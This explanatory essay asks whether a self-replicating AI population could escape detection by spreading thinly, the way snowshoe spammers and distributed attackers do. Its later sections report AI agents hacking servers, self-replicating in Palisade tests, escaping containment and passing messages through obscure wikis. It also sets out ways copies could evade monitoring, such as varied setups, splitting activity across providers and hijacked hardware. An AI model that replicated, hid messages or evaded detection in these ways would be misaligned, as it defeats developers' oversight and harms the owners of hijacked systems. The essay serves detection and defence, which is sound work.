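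The researchers grouped the 90 periods into 35 campaigns. In two of these, the attackers broke into a machine, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of the break-ins. The attacking machines averaged about two guesses an hour on any one server, so a filter that counted failures on each server separately would have missed every campaign. But many of the attacking machines tried dozens of servers, and a filter that added up each address's failures across the network could have caught most of the campaigns.

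It would have missed at least three attacks. In one, 1,734 machines each averaged fewer than six guesses an hour during October and November 2009. In another, 88 machines tried six usernames that all existed at the laboratory, so the attacker had evidently chosen the laboratory as a target. So most of the attackers had spread their guesses thinly over servers, but only a few had also spread them over enough attacking machines to be missed.

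In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr proposed another way to link such machines. They reasoned that an operator would probably run the same password-guessing software on all of them to save money and effort, so the software could identify the campaign.

### A port scan in five parts

A server can accept connections on 65,535 numbered ports, and a port scan checks which ones are open. On 16 September 2026, five addresses at the hosting network PFCLOUD together scanned every port except 5141 on one server in Finland. Each address covered about 13,000 ports, and the scan took 10 hours and 41 minutes.

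These details come from *Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026). Its author is an automated agent that writes weekly reports on networks with a reputation for tolerating abuse. No human analyst seems to have published a separate account of the scan, so the details are only as reliable as the agent's queries.

The evidence that one operator controlled all five addresses is strong. The addresses opened 65,540 connections in total, so they repeated almost no ports. Five unrelated scanners that each picked a fifth of the ports at random would have covered only about 44,000, or 67%. The addresses were also in the same block of 32, ran the same six services and set up their connections in the same distinctive way. Matching software would have been weaker evidence by itself, since kevlar-agent found another server image in use at two different hosting companies.

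The evidence that the division helped the operator is much weaker. kevlar-agent concluded that the division kept each address below "most per-source alert thresholds", but didn't name any of those thresholds. Ordinary visitors use only a few of a server's ports, so a filter could set its limit far below 13,000 ports. The same weekly report singles out another address for trying about 585 ports in 74 minutes.

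A more cautious operator could have used 5,000 addresses and tried about 13 ports from each. The server would still have received at least 65,000 connection attempts, nearly all to ports that no honest visitor uses. Its owner could have counted them without knowing who sent them.

Finding the 5,000 addresses would be harder. Javed and Paxson describe an earlier method, by Gates, that looks for scanners that together cover many targets with little overlap. It would suit this case well, but it needs a list of known scanners, and an address that tries only 13 ports might not be on that list.

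### Copying AI models through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but some have copied competitors' models without permission. Copying a model this way can take millions of answers, far more than one account could request without standing out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

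Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) named seven companies and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) summarised an earlier letter to US lawmakers that linked Alibaba to 28.8 million exchanges from late April to early June. The table uses rounded figures from the report and the letter to show how many exchanges each account made.

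| Company and period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,000 | 280 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |

The averages assume that every account was active throughout, so accounts that lasted only part of the period must have been busier. The Zhipu row also assumes that the accounts and the exchanges belong to the same ten days. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how much activity draws attention to an account. A programmer with an automated coding tool could send dozens or hundreds of requests a day, so most of these averages wouldn't look unusual, although 860 might.

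A single request also revealed little. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. The pattern became clear when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Other clues came from how the companies ran their accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, much as using several registrars can hide a bulk purchase of domains.

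Even when accounts were clearly connected, it could be hard to tell who was using them. The companies generally reached Claude through resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

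SenseTime got some of its data by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Those people had their own reasons for using the model, so their requests wouldn't necessarily have the repetition that exposed the other campaigns.

OpenAI and Google have also reported copying. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google identified a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English, and said its systems recognised the attack in real time. These reports show that the copying went beyond Claude, but they don't show how thinly the operators spread their activity.

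The companies making these accusations compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, naming six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. The advisory adds some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies.

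Some of Anthropic's defences work without identifying every account. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes its answers less useful for training another model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new methods have cut the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the company's figure for the reasoning text itself, a 10- to 100-fold reduction.

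If each exchange now yields that much less, a copier would need 10 to 100 times as many exchanges to collect the same data, no matter how many accounts it used. But Anthropic can measure only the copying it detects. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, the company also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and had a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is a share of requests, a million legitimate requests could still produce up to 1,000 false alarms.

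### Who can see enough of the sources

As with spamtrap hits, dividing the activity among more sources didn't reduce the total, but the total was easier to work out for some operations than for others.

The port scan was the easiest, because every connection had to reach the same server. It lasted less than 11 hours, and a description of it appeared five days later.

A site's logs contain a whole password-guessing campaign if the guessers concentrate on that site, as the 88 machines apparently did at Berkeley, but only a small part of it if they attack many sites. An attacker who made 45 guesses a day at each of 1,000 similar sites could make 45,000 a day without setting off Javed and Paxson's alarm at any of them.

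The sites could still detect that attacker by comparing their logs. Javed and Paxson found traces of 16 of the 35 Berkeley campaigns in data from four other sites. In the large campaigns that reached several sites, about 70% of the attacking machines, on average, appeared at more than one site. During one campaign, the guessing in Berkeley and Norway sped up, slowed down and paused in nearly the same pattern, with a lag between the two.

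With AI models, competing companies each hold part of the evidence. NSA, CISA and FBI reported that the Chinese companies used several providers and platforms to avoid "single-point detection". Zhipu, for example, had another American company's model solve hacking exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the answers, so neither American company's records would have shown the whole operation.

The operators of a group of deceptive dating apps went further and gave each provider's model a different job. Claude conducted the conversations, about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, while other models suggested replies for paid human workers and made profile pictures. Anthropic said the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Providers couldn't expose such a scheme by adding up similar activity, since each holds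 a different kind of evidence. They would have to recognise that the different kinds of evidence came from the same scheme.

The three agencies recommend comparing activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working together on detection through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). Uren expects government action to have little effect, because the resellers also serve students, programmers and other paying customers, who would keep them in business even without AI companies as customers.

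Complete records aren't enough if nobody knows what to look for. The Berkeley laboratory had the logs of a successful break-in and still seems to have missed it. Javed and Paxson's method worked because they knew how many logins normally fail. Normal use of an AI model is much harder to define than normal use of a server's ports, because honest customers also send large numbers of similar prompts, while honest visitors to a server have no reason to try every port.

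These operations lasted a long time, which fits the idea that dilution lasts longest where no single observer sees enough of the sources. The Hail Mary Cloud attacked servers across the internet for years. According to the agencies, DeepSeek had been copying American models since at least late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's first public report. Three cases can't establish a rule, though, and somebody eventually noticed all three. An operation spread across enough observers might never have been reported.

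## Could a distributed AI population avoid detection by spreading itself thin?

A distributed AI population would be many copies of an AI system running on scattered servers without the developers' permission, buying or stealing the computing power they need. Nobody has documented one. A single copy could probably go unnoticed for some time, because a rented server running an AI model looks much like any other rented server. A large population would be harder to hide than a snowshoe spam operation, mainly because a running model can't be divided into pieces as small as an email.

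Somebody is much more likely to notice at least one copy in a large population than to notice any particular copy. If each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of attracting somebody's attention in a year, the chance that somebody notices at least one of 1,000 copies is 63%. If the chance per copy is 1%, the chance of noticing at least one rises to 99.996%.

Someone who notices one copy may still miss the rest of the population. They may mistake it for ordinary malware or a customer's forgotten project and shut it down without investigating further. The other copies are in danger only if the first one leads investigators to them, or if someone combines weak evidence about many of them.

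### The rogue replication argument

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out the argument in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In its scenario, a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, get outside the developer's control through theft, a leak or open publication. Agents running on those weights then earn or steal money, spend it on computing power and make more copies. They survive shutdown attempts by spreading over many small, hidden groups of machines, much as a snowshoe operator spreads over many small blocks of addresses. METR found no decisive barrier to any of this, but it was writing about future systems, not the models of 2024.

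RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2025, tests four parts of replication: obtaining resources, copying the weights out, installing them on new machines and staying in operation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 task families. It did well at obtaining computing power, but models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. RepliBench scored each skill separately, so a model that could do every part might still fail to do them in sequence.

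In a simplified test of replication across computers, the best success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Two months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that a real loss of control would require many such abilities to work together over long periods, and that this was "beyond current systems".

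### Copying from server to server

In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues) reported the first tests that combined hacking with self-replication. Researchers at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

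| Model | Released | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because only their developers hold the weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy breaking into the next server. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction.

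Such chains usually failed in the larger series of tests. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt per step, it would complete all three in about one of every 1,000 runs. An agent outside a test could try again, but every failed break-in might attract attention.

The targets were easy because each server had one simple weakness, lacked a firewall and intrusion detection, and stored login details where the agent could find them. The researchers also gave the agent the server's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, but they didn't test whether the agent could do this.

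The agents had also been told to replicate. Research on whether a model would replicate without being told to usually puts it under some pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process repeatedly scales it down. Making another copy may be a reasonable way to do that job, so an agent that does so wouldn't be showing a lasting wish to spread. But an agent could spread without such a wish if extra computing power helped with its task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests this motive for unauthorised deployments inside AI companies, since developers train models to pursue their tasks aggressively.

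Sceptics can point to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, in which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on how well each measured what it claimed to. They called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they examined disagreed. One had a model copy itself to a machine it could already use, and the other was RepliBench. But their search ended in August 2025, so they didn't include the Palisade tests. They also argue that nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. If they're right, the evidence will look weak as long as researchers test responsibly.

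### What AI agents have done on the open internet

According to Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to contain them. A group of OpenAI's agents did both in the spring and summer of 2026, when it attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But a full escape, in which a system keeps running beyond its developer's reach, was still hypothetical in October.

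The best evidence so far on how scattered AI activity is discovered comes from a separate group of agents, which outside researchers attribute to OpenAI. These agents apparently ran on the company's own systems and had permission to use the web, so they were not a distributed population. But they left traces on many websites whose owners did not know what the traces were.

The most conspicuous traces were at RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May 2026. RubyGems noticed at once, closed registration for four days and removed over 500 packages. Security companies named the campaign but couldn't work out its purpose, because the packages were collecting information that British local councils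 had already published. The campaign wasn't attributed to OpenAI's agents until four months later. Five more packages in late May and 83 in June don't seem to have caused alarm.

The quieter activity lasted longer. Agents began posting links on DseWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, on 24 May, according to a timeline by the programmer Willison. They used it as a message board for roughly two months, Fortune (2026) reported, and the public learned of it only in September. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) also describes close to 30 edits that agents made to a high-school chemistry wiki between May and July.

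Once someone had found one good example, volunteers quickly found more. Within hours of the first report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. Most of the sites had only a handful of posts, and much of the activity was not independently confirmed. The volunteers could read the messages but usually couldn't tell which company was running the agents.

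These cases support both sides. The loud activity set off an alarm within about a day, while the thinly spread activity went unreported for months. But both kinds left public traces, and one discovery exposed many sites. The count would miss any agents that didn't use those names and phrases.

### Where the comparison with spam holds

| | Snowshoe spam | Distributed AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful unit | One message | One running model, or an account with a service that runs one |
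| Contact with strangers | Millions of recipients | Possibly few, unless the copies earn money from the public |
| Routine inspection | Receivers check every message | Nobody checks what every rented server is doing |
| Cost of another source | Well under $1 a month for an address | Hundreds to thousands of dollars a month for a server |
| Loss when a defender finds one source | A cheap address | A server, and possibly the model's software, records and accounts |

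The AI has the advantage in the second and third rows. A spammer has to write to strangers, and any of their addresses may be a spamtrap, but a copy that writes software for one customer might deal with very few people. Mail server operators also have a reason to assess every sender, whereas a hosting company mostly hears about a customer when a bill goes unpaid or somebody complains. The AI may therefore face no threshold until it does something an outsider notices.

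The first and fourth rows give reasons to doubt that an AI population could hide this way. Each additional copy of an AI needs its own computing power, and obtaining it requires payments, logins and dealings with suppliers or victims.

The earlier formula can include this upkeep. Let W be the work the population wants to do, N the number of copies, m the upkeep activity each copy needs, and p the chance that any one action produces evidence. On average, the population produces p(W + Nm) pieces of evidence, and each copy produces p(W/N + m). For spam, m is close to zero, so adding sources reduces the evidence per source while barely adding to the total. For AI copies, the evidence per copy never falls below pm, and each added copy raises the total by pm.

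A large AI population should also be easier to notice than a small one if a defender can add up the evidence from all its copies. A spam campaign gets no easier to notice as it grows if its trap hits increase no faster than the square root of the number of addresses. An AI population's evidence grows faster than that, in direct proportion to the number of copies, once upkeep makes up most of its activity.

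### What each copy costs to run

Some of the largest open-weight models have about a trillion numerical weights, which take up 1 terabyte of memory at one byte each. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights and a little working space. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the server costs 8 × $2.50 × 24 = $480 a day, so 1,000 copies, each on its own server, would need $480,000 a day, or about $175 million a year.

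That price may be too low. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100 chips, which have only 80 gigabytes each, at $5 to $8 an hour in 2026. At the top of that range, $4 per chip per hour, the large server would cost $768 a day. Smaller models are much cheaper to run.

| Model and hardware | Rent per copy per day | Rent for 1,000 copies per day |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at one byte each, eight 141 GB chips | $480 | $480,000 |
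| One trillion parameters at half a byte each, four 141 GB chips | $240 | $240,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, two H100 chips | $120 to $192 | $120,000 to $192,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one A100 chip | $24 to $48 | $24,000 to $48,000 |

The first two rows use the $2.50 price, and the others use Air and colleagues' range. Over a 30-day month, the eight-chip server costs $14,400, about 24,000 times as much as a leased IPv4 address at the March 2026 price. Even the cheapest model in the table costs more than 1,000 times as much as an address. An operator can afford to leave most of a block of addresses idle to look harmless, but leaving AI servers idle for the same purpose is expensive.

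One server can work on many tasks at once, so agents could share servers, which would lower the cost of each agent but concentrate the population in fewer places. If each server ran 20 agents in parallel, each agent would cost $24 a day, and 1,000 agents would need only 50 servers. The population would then be in 50 places instead of 1,000, and closing one server would stop 20 agents.

A model too small to earn the rent on its hardware would not survive, however low that rent was. A copy of a trillion-parameter model would have to earn $20 an hour, day and night, while a copy of the smallest model in the table would need $1 or $2. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which sides with those who are worried, defines its subject as AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. It calls them a "near-term possibility" and mentions people who already use agents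 for trading and freelance work. Those people supply the accounts and the starting money, so their experiments don't yet show an agent supporting itself.

### Earning the rent creates evidence

Suppose the copies earn exactly their rent, in payments of $100, and one payment in 100,000 leads somebody to investigate. Both figures are invented. A thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model would need 4,800 payments a day, or about 1.75 million a year, which would lead to about 17.5 investigations. Each copy would have a 1.7% chance of being investigated during the year, but the chance that no copy was investigated would be about 1 in 40 million.

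A thousand copies of the small model, at $24 a day each, would need 87,600 payments a year. Those payments would lead to 0.9 investigations on average, with a 42% chance of none. Lower rent therefore makes detection less likely, because the copies need fewer dealings with other people. Air and colleagues expect each generation to make replication possible on cheaper hardware. Fewer, larger payments would also lead to fewer investigations, if large payments didn't attract closer checks.

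A distributed AI population could avoid paying rent by hijacking servers, but whoever pays for a hijacked server may notice that it has slowed down or that the bill has grown. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed AI models to hijack and recruited other agents for a cryptomining operation. Most servers also lack the chips to run a capable model, so a population that relied on hijacking would be searching for the same scarce machines.

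A copy could also use a hosted service, where a company runs the model and the agent sends it requests. The agent then needs only a small, cheap computer, so an extra source costs almost as little as it does for a spammer. But the company can see every request and can close the accounts. Spreading requests across accounts can work for a while, as it did with the 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude, but the provider was still able to link them. A population split between several providers would be harder to recognise, but it would have no weights of its own and would depend on companies that could cut it off.

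### Who could add up the evidence

Several kinds of organisation would hold part of the evidence.

| Observer | What it could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and cloud companies | Customers' names and payments, use of chips, large file transfers, newly installed AI software | Copies at other companies |
| Payment firms | Cards, accounts and payees that several customers share | What the rented computers are doing |
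| Model providers | The requests from every account | Copies that run their own weights |
| Internet scanners | Software that answers connections from the public internet | Software behind a firewall |
| Websites and their users | Posts, uploads and attempted break-ins | Activity on other sites |

A host could easily see the activity of a self-copying AI but would have trouble telling it apart from ordinary use. Copying Qwen3.5-122B moves about 119 gigabytes of weights, and the new copy then puts a steady load on the chips, but legitimate AI companies do the same every day. In the Palisade tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while a 2024 industry report put the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at 10 days. A population that grew quickly could therefore at first spread faster than investigators could find it, as hailstorm spam outpaces blocklists, although it would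 need a steady supply of suitable servers.

Combining evidence from two observers would help detection more than improving either observer's test. Suppose 1,000 illicit AI copies and 100,000 honest customers rent similar servers, and a hosting company's test flags every copy and 1% of the honest customers. Half of the 2,000 flagged customers would be innocent. If a payment firm had an equally accurate test whose mistakes were unrelated to the hosting company's, only about 10 honest customers would fail both. In reality the mistakes would overlap, since a new foreign company with unusual payments may look suspicious to both firms.

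Internet scanners can recognise software however little it does. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet and warns network operators about problems, began daily searches for 15 AI attack tools in autumn 2026. These tools let a language model find and exploit weaknesses with little human help. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 instances on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 the day before. One tool, ARTEX, made up around 70% of the total on most days.

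Monitoring traffic volume would have exposed far fewer addresses than scanning did. Between 9 and 23 November, only a little over 80 addresses running such tools sent traffic to Shadowserver's decoy servers, about 2% of the number found by scanning. However, the decoys cover a small part of the internet, and some of the tools belong to security teams who test only their own systems. Spreading attacks over more machines wouldn't hide a tool from this kind of scan, since each machine's response to the scanner reveals the tool.

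A scan finds only tools that are reachable from the public internet. FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports over 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels in early November, and warns that the true number of installations is probably much higher because others are behind firewalls or on private networks. Shadowserver can't tell what fraction of installations it sees.

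People install these tools and choose the targets, so the 4,200 are not escaped AI systems. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says the tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but with the same techniques as before. ARTEX doesn't contain a model. It sends requests to outside providers, most often for DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, according to the FBI. The providers could therefore recognise installations that no scanner can reach, if they chose to look and could tell an attack from an authorised security test.

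### Who has to check the customer

A host can connect its evidence to a person only if it knows who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. By mid-2025 the department had not issued a final rule, so companies were still largely deciding for themselves how much to check.

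Such a rule would target a population's weakest point by making it harder to open 1,000 accounts than one. The models tested in RepliBench had trouble with identity checks in 2025, but other scores have risen so quickly that this is weak reassurance in late 2026. The proposal also covered only foreign customers of American companies. A verified company name may mean little, as the shell companies behind snowshoe spam showed, and an AI with a willing human partner could use that person's genuine documents.

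Sharing information about abuse works better for addresses than for customers. Shadowserver sends networks free daily reports of the attack tools it finds on their addresses, and anyone can look up an address on Spamhaus' lists. A host that receives a report can check the machine and perhaps the rest of the customer's account, but it usually can't tell whether the customer has accounts elsewhere. Spamhaus' ROKSO register fills that gap for known spammers, but nothing similar seems to exist for people who rent AI chips. Such a register would need evidence against a named operator, and it would seriously harm any honest business listed by mistake.

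### Would capable copies still look alike?

Spammers give themselves away by reusing names, templates and suppliers. A capable AI could use different ones for each copy of itself, so methods developed against human spammers might fail against it.

The Palisade tests offer some support. The agents transferred the weights in several ways and set up each copy with different folders, scripts and settings, although nobody had asked them to vary their methods. A defender who searched for one exact arrangement would have missed most of the other copies. Air and colleagues give this variety as one reason detection would be difficult, and warn that a population spread over many owners' machines would have "no single off switch".

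Outside the laboratory, however, some agents have left obvious clues to their origin. At RubyGems, hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. Those agents apparently weren't trying to hide their origin, so the case is weak evidence about agents that tried, but it does show that capable agents aren't necessarily discreet. Copies of one model also tend to make similar choices when they face similar problems, so a defender who captures one copy can run it to learn how the others are likely to behave. A captured spam server reveals much less about the operator's other servers.

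The copies' habits might still identify only the model they run on. If that model were a popular open-weight system, thousands of honest customers would be running it too, and their agents would choose similar names and write similar code. The defender would need something unique to this population, such as a shared payment account, a common message board or a set of instructions passed from copy to copy.

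Sceptics reply that some needs remain however much the copies vary. Every copy needs chips, electricity and a connection, and will lose them if nobody pays. Copies that work together must also exchange messages somewhere. Defenders therefore know where to look, and the copies can't disguise these needs entirely. But honest customers have the same needs, so sharing them isn't enough to link customers to one another. A host, a payment firm or a model provider can make that link when it sees several customers meeting a need in the same unusual way.

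Copies that shared nothing would be hard to link to one another, but they would lose much of the benefit of being a population. They couldn't pool their earnings, warn one another or replace a lost server from common funds. Each would have to cover its own costs of $480 or $24 a day, and a copy that failed to do so would disappear without anybody having to find it.
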